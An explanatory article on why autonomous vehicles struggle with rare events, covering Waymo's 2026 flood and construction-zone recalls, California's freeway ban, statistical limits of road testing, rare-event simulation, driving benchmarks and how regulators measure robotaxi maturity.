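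Slowing down was a reasonable first response. It works well for a doubtful lidar detection, because the evidence usually improves as the car gets closer. Getting closer to water may not help, because neither cameras nor lidar measure its depth directly. Cameras record the surface and its reflections, and laser light can bounce off the surface without returning to the sensor. A car with a detailed height map of the road could estimate the depth from the position of the water's edge. If the edge is 40 centimetres higher than the lowest part of the dip, the water is about 40 centimetres deep at that lowest point. But this wouldn't show how fast the water was flowing or whether it had washed away part of the road.

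The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads that were likely to flood. This interim measure narrowed the operational design domain without making the cars better at handling water. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report on 6 May. The company said it was working on "additional software safeguards", according to Transport Topics (2026).

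Later that month, in Atlanta, another Waymo ended up in water almost as high as its headlights. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reports that the company then paused service in six cities. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) lists five: Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio. The April restrictions already applied to every vehicle in the recall. It is unclear whether the restrictions covered the Atlanta road and failed, or whether the road was a slower street they did not cover.

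### Stalled in San Francisco

In San Francisco that autumn, Waymo's cars had the opposite problem. On Wednesday 18 November, a storm dropped 2.31 inches (59 mm) of rain on the city centre, the most for that date since 1918. Waymo had followed the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road, but the mayor, Daniel Lurie, still counted at least five stuck on flooded streets, according to Infobae.

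One Waymo robotaxi stopped at Oak and Cole streets in the lane with the least water, which other drivers needed. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes another that sat in the middle of a road and told its rider to stay inside. A passenger, Amy Gutiérrez, said her car stopped at a flooded intersection and staff tried for half an hour before they managed to move it remotely to the right-hand lane. Even if her account is accurate, the staff may only have suggested a path, since Waymo says they don't drive the cars.

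The cars in San Francisco may have stopped because their software classified the water as too deep. If so, they responded as the San Antonio car should have, though they stopped in a worse place. Waymo hasn't confirmed this, and water may instead have damaged at least one car, since Infobae describes a car on Bayshore Boulevard as disabled. If Waymo had made its software more cautious about water since the spring, that would be the obvious explanation for the change from failing to stop to stopping in a bad place, but it is unknown whether Waymo did so.

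Waymo suspended its Bay Area service shortly after 11 a.m. that day and resumed it on the Thursday. It was more cautious with the next storm. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026), the company stopped service there at 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November, before the expected flooding, and planned to resume it gradually over the coming days. It said that operating responsibly "means knowing when to stay off the roads".

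A weather forecast gives warning hours in advance and doesn't depend on the car's confidence, so it avoids both errors. But it can't show which streets are under water, so acting on it means suspending service everywhere, including on the many streets that never flood.

### Driving into closed lanes

Waymo's cars also repeatedly drove into construction zones on freeways. The company's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026) lists six events in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April 2026 in which cars failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into closed lanes.

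The Phoenix closures were planned, so they hardly surprised the people who run the roads. Matthew Raifman, the Berkeley researcher who called Waymo's July failures foreseeable, told the New York Times that some events are edge cases for automated vehicles "but not necessarily edge cases for transportation". A company can add a planned closure to the map instead of relying on the car to recognise it.

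Waymo says that in the May events the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The second failure can happen even with a perfect novelty detector. If the planner's penalty is 10 points for crossing a line of cones and 50 for staying near an apparent hazard, the vehicle will cross the cones even though the software has detected every one.

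Elliot Slade's ride through a construction zone that month shows how many warnings a car can fail to act on. Slade told the New York Times that his car accelerated to freeway speed in the closed lane and wove past a truck and workers while police sounded their sirens and shouted at it to stop. His call for support went unanswered. This is a passenger's account, but it is consistent with the defect described in the recall report, that cars could enter construction zones and "drive at speed".

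Waymo had updated the software on all 3,871 recalled vehicles by 29 June. The new version was meant to recognise construction zones better and give them more priority. It also slowed the car for possible construction zones, not only confirmed ones. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, and public rides resumed in late July, according to The Star.

The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's new recall documents list eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. These presumably include three cars that entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. Waymo tightened its restrictions on 6 November, but three more cars drove into a coned-off construction zone on 9 November, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. Waymo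 reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 incidents.

The repeated failures give Koopman's argument some support. After May, Waymo knew that construction zones were a problem, yet its updated software still failed in some of them. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Outsiders can't tell whether the update reduced the failure rate without knowing how many construction zones the cars passed correctly.

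### Police who change the rules

On 6 November a Waymo tried to pass police cars on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. The California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break to allow time to clear debris from the road. In a traffic break, patrol cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder, and an officer steered into its path. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that several officers used their cars to block it and that it finally stayed back with the other traffic.

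Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls being confused by his first traffic break. He slowed down and stayed behind the police car without knowing what the manoeuvre was called or why the police were doing it, because he assumed that an officer swerving with the lights on didn't want him to overtake. Software without that general understanding may treat a weaving patrol car like any slow vehicle with a gap beside it. The cause in this case is unconfirmed.

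NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote on 8 July that the agency had found "a clear pattern" of automated vehicles interfering with police, firefighters and paramedics. He added that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'".

A different error occurred in May at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic by hand. Tiền Phong reports that a Waymo recognised the officer's signal to stop and waited at the line. Crossing vehicles then hid the officer. When the intersection looked clear, the car set off without a new signal from the officer and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind the obstruction. Waymo found that the software didn't reliably keep obeying the officer's instruction while the officer was out of view. It said this was the only crash it had linked to the fault.

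Losing sight of the officer was no evidence that the instruction had changed, so the car's belief that it had to wait should have stayed almost the same. Uber's software in Tempe made a similar mistake when it discarded its record of the pedestrian's earlier movement each time it reclassified her. Both systems had interpreted something correctly and then stopped using that information.

### California's freeway ban

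California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November, and the order became public on 17 November. The department said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working, according to KPBS's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) quotes the department as saying that the November incidents followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions" after the incidents of 18 May. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

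The ban has no fixed end date. Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, and the DMV will then review the evidence, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Until then, Waymo can continue testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

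On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned officers directing traffic, and Waymo had finished the software update for it on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The other concerned closed freeway lanes. As of 30 November Waymo had no final remedy for that defect and was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime.

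An update doesn't necessarily end a problem. Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because they had passed school buses stopped with their red lights flashing. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the fix had worked, and The Straits Times reports that most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it had installed it.

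## Training and testing for rare events

Waymo updated its software to stop its cars from passing school buses, and a school district also tried to help train the cars to stop for its buses. The district's effort didn't work, according to a March 2026 Wired article that Koopman cites in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. Koopman speculates that the cause is end-to-end learning, in which a single network turns sensor data into driving decisions, because engineers can't easily work out which new examples would correct a bad behaviour. Even if every fix worked, fixing surprises one at a time could take a very long time.

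### Fixing surprises one at a time

Suppose a vehicle can't handle 1,000 kinds of event, and each kind occurs once per million miles on average. The vehicle then meets one of them every 1,000 miles on average. If its developers enable it to handle 100 of these kinds, the average distance between events it can't handle grows only to 1,111 miles.

The table shows what happens if the developers keep going and fix each kind the first time a test car meets it.

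| Kinds fixed | Test miles needed to find them | Miles between surprises afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 105,000 | 1,111 |
| 500 | 693,000 | 2,000 |
| 900 | 2.3 million | 10,000 |
| 990 | 4.6 million | 100,000 |

The early fixes achieve little, but after about five million miles the vehicle is 100 times better. This happens only because every kind of rare event is equally likely, so the test cars soon encounter nearly all the kinds.

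Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, shows how much depends on that assumption. He compares two examples in which a vehicle meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles and developers test for a billion miles. In the first, there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. The test cars meet each kind about ten times, so the developers can fix practically all of them. In the second, there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. The test cars meet only about 1% of the kinds, and fixing all of those increases the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

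The second example has a heavy tail, which means that events too rare to show up in testing make up much of the total risk. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a summary of his argument, Koopman concludes that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving the vehicles and fixing each failure as it occurs. Whether real roads have a heavy tail is an open question, and Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide.

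A company could use its own logs to roughly estimate the chance that the next event will be of a new kind. The Good–Turing estimate, a rule from statistics, takes this chance to be the share of logged events whose kind has appeared only once. After a billion miles, almost no kind would have appeared just once in Koopman's first example, while about 99% of the logged events in the second would be the only one of their kind.

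The result depends on how finely engineers sort the events. Koopman's team found an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. New training data might fix two seemingly different surprises, a child in a yellow raincoat and a worker in a yellow vest. If many surprises share a cause like this, the tail of rare events is less heavy than a list of incidents suggests.

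Ordinary things can combine in a huge number of ways. Koopman compares a person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign with a construction worker holding a stop sign on a loose pole. A car should stop at the fixed sign and go once the person has crossed, but at the worker's sign it should wait until the worker turns the sign around. With 100 ordinary features, there are 4,950 pairs and about 3.9 million groups of four. Most of these combinations don't change what the car should do, but nobody has a list of the ones that do.

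### How many miles show that an event is rare

Suppose a fleet has driven *n* miles without a certain event. If the event occurs at random at a rate of *λ* per mile, the probability of such a clean record is *e*^(−*λn*). Setting this to 5% gives

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, the chance of a record with no events would be less than 5%. Statisticians therefore call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound on the rate.

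*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to road deaths. The American rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that automated vehicles did no worse, a fleet would have to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 miles, or about 275 million, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

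By the same method, a single death would raise that requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of only showing that it is below some limit, would take 96 deaths, which at the human rate means driving 8.8 billion miles. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015 without a death, which showed only that their death rate was probably less than about 200 times the human one.

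Injuries are common enough to measure much sooner. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a fleet needs only about 4 million injury-free miles to show, with the same confidence, that it matches them.

Large fleets have since made the 275 million miles achievable. If Waymo's fleet of nearly 4,000 cars averages 100 miles per car per day, it covers that distance in less than two years. But Kalra and Paddock asked whether a company could prove its cars safe before releasing them to the public, and a robotaxi fleet gathers most of its miles afterwards. Each software update also weakens the evidence, because the old miles count only if the new version is at least as safe.

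The 3/*n* rule also works for a single kind of hazard if *n* counts encounters instead of miles. A fleet that passes 300 freeway lane closures without an error has shown only that it probably fails at fewer than 1 in 100. To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, it would have to pass 30,000 closures without an error. A company can therefore release an update that fixes most of a problem and have no quick way to tell from road driving whether the rest remains.

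### The curse of rarity

Rare events are also hard to learn from. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), Liu and Feng attribute this to how neural networks train. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples and calculates what small change to the network's settings would improve the result for each one. It then averages these changes to estimate the gradient, the direction in which the network should change, and adjusts the settings accordingly.

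If one training example in a million shows a dangerous event, only about one in every 1,000 batches of 1,000 examples will include one. The ordinary examples may contribute nothing useful on average, but each pushes the model's settings a little in a random direction. A million random pushes typically add up to about 1,000 times the size of one push, which is far more than the single push from the dangerous example.

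Liu and Feng put this into a theorem. They define the rarity *r* of dangerous events as −log₁₀ *p*, where *p* is the events' share of the data, so one in a million has a rarity of 6. Under certain assumptions,

$$\sigma^2_{\text{all data}} \ge 10^{\,r}\,\sigma^2_{\text{dangerous events only}}$$

where *σ*² is the variance of the gradient estimate, a measure of its noise. Ignoring the ordinary examples leaves the average unchanged and reduces the variance by a factor of at least 10^*r*, which is a million in this case.

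The main assumption is that ordinary examples contribute nothing on average. This is plausible for a program that only has to learn when crashes happen, but less so for perception, because a network learns what a pedestrian looks like mostly from ordinary pedestrians. Ignoring ordinary data also doesn't add dangerous examples, and a vehicle collects fewer of these per mile as it becomes safer.

Engineers can give rare examples extra weight, but Liu and Feng say that such methods usually cope with imbalances between common and rare examples of less than 1,000 to 1, while the imbalances in safety-critical driving often exceed a million to 1. Mobileye's *Why learning from data gets harder in the tail* describes another source of noise. A driver often has several safe options, such as slowing down or changing lanes, but a recording shows only the one the driver took. These choices even out over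 thousands of similar scenes, but a rare scene may appear only a handful of times.

Koopman's argument depends on the shape of the distribution, which Liu and Feng consider "not essential" to the problem. They are right about learning from a fixed set of data, since dangerous events are equally scarce in both of Koopman's examples. But the shape determines whether more driving will help. A billion more miles would solve the problem in his first example and barely affect it in the second.

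### Making dangerous encounters more common

In a simulator, engineers can make dangerous events happen more often and then correct for having done so. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously on 1 trip in 100,000, and the automated vehicle crashes in a tenth of these cases. Its crash rate is one per million trips, so engineers would have to simulate about 100 million ordinary trips to record 100 crashes. If they make the other car cut in on half of all trips, the vehicle crashes on 1 trip in 20, and about 2,000 trips are enough. This makes the cut-in 50,000 times as common as in real traffic, so they divide the simulated crash rate by 50,000 to get the real rate of one per million trips.

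In general, the estimate after *n* tests is

$$P(\text{crash}) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where *c* is 1 if a test ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't, *p*(*x*) is the probability of that sequence of traffic movements on real roads, and *q*(*x*) is its probability in the test.

O'Kelly and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-Event Simulation*, used this method in a motorway simulation and needed 2 to 20 times fewer tests than with ordinary traffic. Deciding which vehicle should do what, and when, is hard because a simulated car that can choose among 33 actions every tenth of a second has far too many possible sequences of actions to test them all.

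In 2023 Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to make this choice. The surrounding cars drive normally most of the time, but at selected moments one of them makes a dangerous move. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, their paper in *Nature*, reports that ordinary reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error from rewards, made no progress on a related task of causing crashes, because almost every moment of driving was harmless. The team therefore removed the harmless moments, 99.3% of the time steps, from the training data, and the network then learned to cause crashes.

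The table shows how many tests the team needed to estimate a vehicle's crash rate to within 30%.

| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Accelerated testing | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
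| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | About 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | About 180,000 times |

The evidence is strongest for the short highway, where the team ran 234 million tests in ordinary simulated traffic. The vehicle crashed in about 1.6 of every 10 million of those tests, compared with about 3 of every 1,000 accelerated tests. After reweighting, the accelerated results matched the ordinary ones in overall crash rate, types of crash and severity. On the test tracks, a real Lincoln running Autoware, an open-source driving system, drove among virtual cars. Driving 25 million real laps to check those results was not feasible, so the largest speed-ups have the least direct support.

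Reweighting gives the right answer on average only if the test can produce every sequence of movements that could cause a real crash. The team varied the road layout and the behaviour of other vehicles but left out weather. The virtual cars also reflect no laser light and throw up no spray, so these tests can't show how a real lidar would handle reflections or spray. The method speeds up the search for dangerous versions of known traffic situations, but it can't find hazards that the simulation doesn't include, such as floods.

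The estimate is also only as accurate as the assumptions about traffic. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that traffic models fitted to real data often produce unrealistic collision rates, largely because they represent extreme behaviour poorly. In the cut-in example, if the engineers assumed a frequency of 1 in 100,000 trips but the real frequency were 1 in 10,000, the estimated crash rate would be ten times too low, however many tests they ran.

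### Searching fleet logs

Companies also search their vehicles' past recordings for rare events. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo did this to build a public collection of difficult scenes. Software searched 6.39 million miles of logs for situations such as a cyclist losing control, an animal on the road or a person in uniform directing traffic. The team also used Google's Gemini model to search for particular unusual objects. The automatic search kept 6,888 miles, and human reviewers accepted about 30% of those, leaving 0.03% of the original driving. The published collection has 4,021 short clips, each with video from eight cameras.

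That is about one mile in every 3,100, so a robotaxi covering 100 miles a day would drive such a mile about once a month. These scenes are scarce in ordinary datasets, but they are far more common than the once-in-100-billion-miles surprises in Koopman's second example. The search also relies partly on labels from Waymo's perception software, so a rule that looks for an object's label would miss any object the software missed.

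Companies with software in ordinary cars have far more driving to search. Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems, receives daily uploads from more than 8 million vehicles, according to its *Diagnosing the long tail*. If each vehicle drives 30 miles a day, the fleet covers 240 million miles daily, and an event that happens once per 100 billion miles would occur about every 14 months. A fleet of this size weakens Koopman's argument considerably, provided the car records the event and someone can find it.

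Rare events are difficult to find when nobody knows what to look for. Tesla proposed a method called shadow mode, in which the software runs in the background while a person drives, and the company looks for cases where the software would have driven differently. The company doesn't have to define the event in advance. But there are often several safe ways to drive, so many of these differences will be harmless. Liu and Feng also note that Tesla's method hasn't been described in detail in the research literature. Mobileye says that collecting more data brings diminishing returns, and it promotes its own tools for identifying important failures and training on them.

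### Scores on recorded drives

The easiest way to test a model on a collection of rare scenes is to replay them. The model receives the recorded camera images and outputs a path, which a program compares with a good one. Researchers call this an open-loop test because the model's output doesn't affect the images it receives next. In a closed-loop test, the model drives a simulated or real car, and each action changes the following scene.

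Closed-loop tests reveal how small errors accumulate, but replayed logs do not. For example, a model might drift 5 centimetres to the side every half second. In a replayed log, each new image comes from the original car's position, so the model is never more than slightly off. In a closed-loop test, the car is a metre out of position after ten seconds, and the model may receive images unlike any in its training data.

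A model can even score well on replayed logs without using the camera images. Xu and colleagues cite research on nuScenes, a widely used collection of recorded drives, in which programs did well by simply continuing the car's recent movement. Their own collection makes this harder because they chose moments that call for a decision. It also allows for more than one good answer. Human raters score three possible paths for each scene from 0 to 10, and a model's path receives the score of a rated path if it stays close enough to that path. At 25 mph or more, it must be within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise after three seconds. Beyond those limits the score falls quickly, but never below 4.

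The raters normally take off 2 points for a safety problem and 1 for unnecessary braking, though they can deduct more when a path has several faults. The score therefore penalises both nervous and dangerous driving, but not in proportion to the harm they would do. A safety problem normally loses twice as many points as a needless stop, although a real crash could do a thousand or more times as much harm.

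The models that Xu and colleagues describe in detail scored within a narrow range, from 7.5 to 8.0. In a separate test of Waymo's simple baseline model, training on the rare scenes raised the score only from 7.14 to 7.22. Using more cameras and combining several attempts raised it to 7.39.

A model can also average near 8 despite serious failures. One that scored 8.2 on 95% of scenes and the minimum of 4 on the rest would average 7.99, slightly above the 7.986 of Poutine, the best published model. Poutine's developers also used this score as the training reward, which is a sensible way to improve it but makes it less reliable as independent evidence of good driving.

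### Models that reason in words

Poutine belongs to a newer type of driving model that writes out its reasoning before choosing a path. Such models build on language models trained on large amounts of text and images, so they may recognise a lorry carrying traffic lights even if none appears in their driving data. Liu and Feng suggest using this general knowledge as one way around the curse of rarity, though they warn that language models can produce false information.

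Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that takes in images from several cameras and the car's recent movement, writes a short explanation of what the car should do and why, and then plans a path for about six seconds. Nvidia found that existing collections of driving explanations were often too vague to be useful. Some explanations told the car to be cautious without naming an action. Others gave sunny weather as a reason or referred to events that hadn't happened yet, because the person or program writing them had seen the whole video. Nvidia therefore built a new collection in which each explanation links something visible in the scene to a specific driving decision.

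The results differ by type of test:

- **On recorded drives,** Alpamayo's paths in difficult scenes were up to 12% more accurate than those of a version that planned without reasoning.
- **In closed-loop simulation,** it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters with other road users.
- **On a real car,** it took 99 milliseconds to produce a plan, during which a car at 30 mph travels 1.3 metres.

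The simulation results are the most relevant to safety because the model had to deal with the consequences of its own driving. But with a 35% reduction, a car that had been leaving the road once every 1,000 miles would still do so once every 1,540. All the figures come from Nvidia. The road test shows that the model runs fast enough to drive, which was an obstacle for earlier methods that consult a language model. But a successful test drive is little evidence of how the model handles events that occur once in a million miles.

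A written explanation doesn't necessarily show why the car acted as it did. A model could write that it is stopping for a pedestrian but plan a path that keeps going. Nvidia trained Alpamayo further to make its explanations match its actions, and reports that consistency improved by 37%. It also reports a 45% improvement in reasoning quality, but this was graded by another AI model, which could share some of Alpamayo's mistakes.

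### Surprises that nobody imagined

Koopman objects that simulation "only tests things you have thought of". Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) connect this to the pesticide paradox, an idea from software testing. A pesticide leaves behind the insects that resist it. Similarly, when developers fix a program until it passes a set of tests, the remaining bugs are the ones those tests can't find. Some of these bugs may appear in cases that differ only slightly from ones the program now handles correctly.

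Automatic search can find some crashes that no engineer has scripted. Feng and colleagues' network found one in which three cars boxed in the test vehicle, and another in which one car made the test vehicle brake and a second hit it nearly three seconds later. But the network could only combine movements that the simulator allowed, so it explored new combinations of known behaviour.

World models could widen the range of scenes for training and testing to include ones that no car has recorded. A world model is a network that learns from driving video to predict how a scene will change when the car acts, so developers can use it as a simulator. It might generate a convincing flooded underpass even if its training videos show floods and underpasses only separately. But if those videos rarely show a car entering deep water, its prediction of what the water does to the car may be wrong. A driving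 model trained in that simulator could learn that floods are harmless. Koopman expects generated data to help with some unusual combinations of ordinary things, but bets that it won't be enough.

The best reply to the objection is that training doesn't have to include every surprise if the skills it teaches are general. Liu and Feng point out that people typically learn to drive in less than a hundred hours. This slightly overstates how quickly people learn, since a new driver already has many years' experience of how people, animals and water behave. Developers hope to get roughly the same background knowledge from language and video models.

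Koopman describes seeing a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle, with what looked like a clear gap between them. Something seemed odd, so he slowed down, and then noticed that the dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a leash too thin for him to see. He had never trained for that scene, but he knew enough about dogs to work out that there was a leash, and slowing down gave him time to do so.

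Some evidence suggests that software can transfer skills too. Training with simulated rain improved detection in real rain by a few points, and Alpamayo's reasoning helped most in difficult scenes. Xu and colleagues also argue that models with written reasoning benefit more from extra driving data, even from quite different sources, but their published scores support this only weakly. AutoVLA, which used two extra datasets, scored 7.556, while HMVLM, a similar model trained only on Waymo's scenes, scored 7.736.

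Evidence from the road is less encouraging, because Waymo's cars continued to enter closed lanes and pass stopped school buses after updates meant to prevent both. Since these fixes didn't reliably work in the situations they targeted, developers can't assume that they will help in unfamiliar ones.

Researchers could test for transfer directly by leaving a whole category, such as animals on the road, out of training and checking whether training on other rare events improves how the model handles it. Waymo's collection sorts its clips into 11 categories, which would make this fairly easy. Its standard test set includes some cities that aren't in the training clips, but that tests whether a model can handle new places, which is easier than handling a new kind of event.

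## How maturity is measured

Only the developer of a driving model can leave a whole category of events out of its training to test how well it copes with something new. Regulators and city officials therefore have to judge a robotaxi by what it does on the road. They can use several measures, and the same fleet can look mature by one but not by another.

### Why surprises might be the best test

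Developers mastered routine driving early. By 2014 Google's cars had driven hundreds of thousands of ordinary miles but still couldn't detect a pothole. In *Questions and answers about new self-driving car safety data*, Pritchard (2016) thought it likely that mainstream cars would drive themselves within a few years, on routes they had mastered, in weather they could handle, and with a person ready to take over. If most systems can handle an ordinary street on a dry day, testing them there does little to show which is better. The person in the driver's seat is there to handle what the system can't, so a system is arguably mature when that person has nothing left to do.

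This argument would be weaker if most of the harm on the roads came from ordinary situations, because better routine driving would then save more people than better handling of rare events. It would also be weaker if a company could remove the driver without solving the problem of surprises, by choosing its roads carefully and employing remote staff.

Waymo runs nearly 4,000 cars with nobody in the driver's seat, and some of them still drove into closed freeway lanes. Cars therefore did not have to handle surprises well before the driver could be removed. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that how well cars handle surprises limits where a driverless service can run and how much help it needs from other people.

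### Disengagements

California adopted the first official measure of maturity. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a rule in the California Code of Regulations, required companies testing automated vehicles to record each time automated driving ended because the technology failed or because safety required the test driver to take over.

Google's first report listed 341 disengagements in 424,000 miles, or one every 1,243 miles. Consumer Watchdog's *Why Self-Driving Cars Fail* divides them into 272 cases in which the technology failed and handed control to the driver, and 69 in which the driver decided to intervene. The causes included weather, construction zones, emergency vehicles, reckless road users, and hardware and software faults. The software sometimes mistook overhanging branches for an obstacle or wrongly predicted that pedestrians were about to jaywalk, which fits the popular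 image of automated cars as overcautious.

Google concluded that 11 of the 341 disengagements would have ended in a crash if the driver had not taken over, or one every 38,500 miles. This rate is a much better guide to danger than the total, though it depends on the company's judgement of what would have happened next.

Nissan, Mercedes-Benz, Audi, Bosch and Delphi together reported more than 2,400 disengagements in about 36,000 miles, or one every 15 miles. By this measure, Google's cars appear to have been about 80 times better. But Pritchard warns that the numbers don't reflect the test conditions, and that a single rainy day or a move to San Francisco's hilly, hectic streets could raise a company's count sharply. Tesla reported no disengagements, but also no test miles.

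A company can improve its disengagement rate just by changing its routes. Suppose a car needs help once every 10 miles in the city centre and once every 1,000 miles in a quiet suburb. If it drives 1,000 miles in each, it averages one disengagement every 20 miles. If it drives 100 miles in the centre and 1,900 in the suburb, it averages one every 168 miles, more than eight times better with the same software. A company could also tell its test drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would improve the rate but make testing more dangerous.

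The rule also applied only to testing, so it didn't cover Waymo's paid driverless service. A similar gap affects Tesla's robotaxis. According to The Next Web's *Robotaxis are scaling faster than they can fix the problems*, Tesla's safety monitors sometimes take the wheel when a robotaxi can't merge back into traffic, but the reporting framework for Waymo's driverless cars doesn't capture those interventions.

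### What companies must now report

California's DMV ended disengagement reports with the rules it adopted in April 2026. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department says the reports did not provide "meaningful safety insights" because they included routine and precautionary takeovers. The industry had also opposed the reports. The old rule, as worded, covered only technology failures and takeovers needed for safety, so clearer instructions might have kept some of the other takeovers out of the reports.

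The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes the replacements.

| Report | What it covers | Which vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Immobilisation | A driverless vehicle stops in a traffic lane, can't continue, and needs a crew or a remote driver to move it | Test vehicles and those in service |
| Hard braking | A loss of at least 3 metres per second, with braking above 5 metres per second squared for half a second, where the limit is 35 mph or more | Test vehicles only |
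| System failure | A person takes over because of a malfunction | Vehicles with a person ready to take over |
| Crash | The same details as the federal crash report | Test vehicles and those in service |
| Distance | Miles driven automatically on public roads | Test vehicles and those in service |

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies to report immobilisations every quarter, starting with the first full quarter after the rules take effect. For each immobilisation, the company must give the speed limit, how many minutes the vehicle was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of the company's vehicles stopped at once. This is a real improvement, because the DMV previously learned of such stops only from social media and the news. If the rules took effect on approval, the first quarter covered includes the Fourth of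 July gridlock in San Francisco.

Federal rules require companies to report crashes, and California will keep the same requirement even if the federal government drops it. The federal rules don't require a company to report that its robotaxi blocked a road for an hour if it didn't cause a crash.

The new definition of immobilisation in California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* covers a stop only if someone has to retrieve the vehicle or drive it, on the spot or remotely. A company must therefore report a stop that a remote driver ends after 30 seconds, but not one that a remote assistant's advice ends after 40 minutes. The Assembly's paper uses the December 2025 power cut as an example of immobilisation, yet more than 96% of Waymo's long stops that day ended with the car driving on by itself, so the new definition would leave them out. A company can also reduce the number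 of stops it reports by relying more on advice, even if its cars block the road for just as long.

The other new measures have gaps too. When a test driver takes over because working software has misread a scene, the company may decide that no malfunction occurred and report nothing. Surprises produce this kind of error. The hard-braking report would have missed most of the phantom braking in Tesla's consumer cars, because a typical slowdown of 15 mph over two seconds is only 3.4 metres per second squared. The report includes the type of object the vehicle braked for, which would help to distinguish braking for bags from braking for people, but robotaxis in public service don't have to file it.

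### Minutes of blocked road

The effect of an unplanned stop on other people depends mainly on how long it lasts. Suppose 10 vehicles a minute arrive behind a stopped robotaxi and none can get past. A two-minute stop holds up 20 vehicles for an average of one minute each, or 20 vehicle-minutes. A 45-minute stop holds up 450 vehicles for an average of 22.5 minutes each, or about 10,000 vehicle-minutes. The second stop lasts about 22 times as long and causes about 500 times the delay, not counting the time the queue takes to clear. Yet each adds one to a count of stops lasting two minutes or more.

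Total minutes stopped are more useful than the number of stops, and the worst cases should be listed separately. Even so, a minute stopped on an empty street at 3 a.m. matters less than a minute in front of a fire station. A company could also reduce its total by running fewer cars at rush hour.

Cities have had trouble measuring the maturity of automated vehicles from outside. In January 2023, San Francisco's transportation authority estimated from emergency calls that stops in traffic lanes lasted from minutes to hours. It thought the calls covered only a fraction of the stops, because most reported stops happened late at night, when few people were around, and many people wouldn't think to call 911 about a stationary car. Such counts can also rise simply because more people are there to report the stops.

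### Requests for help and breadth of service

The number of requests for help per mile could reveal difficulties that never cause a vehicle to block a road. No company publishes this figure, and none of California's new reports includes it. In March, Markey (2026) called the industry "deeply opaque about its reliance on human operators" and asked NHTSA to investigate.

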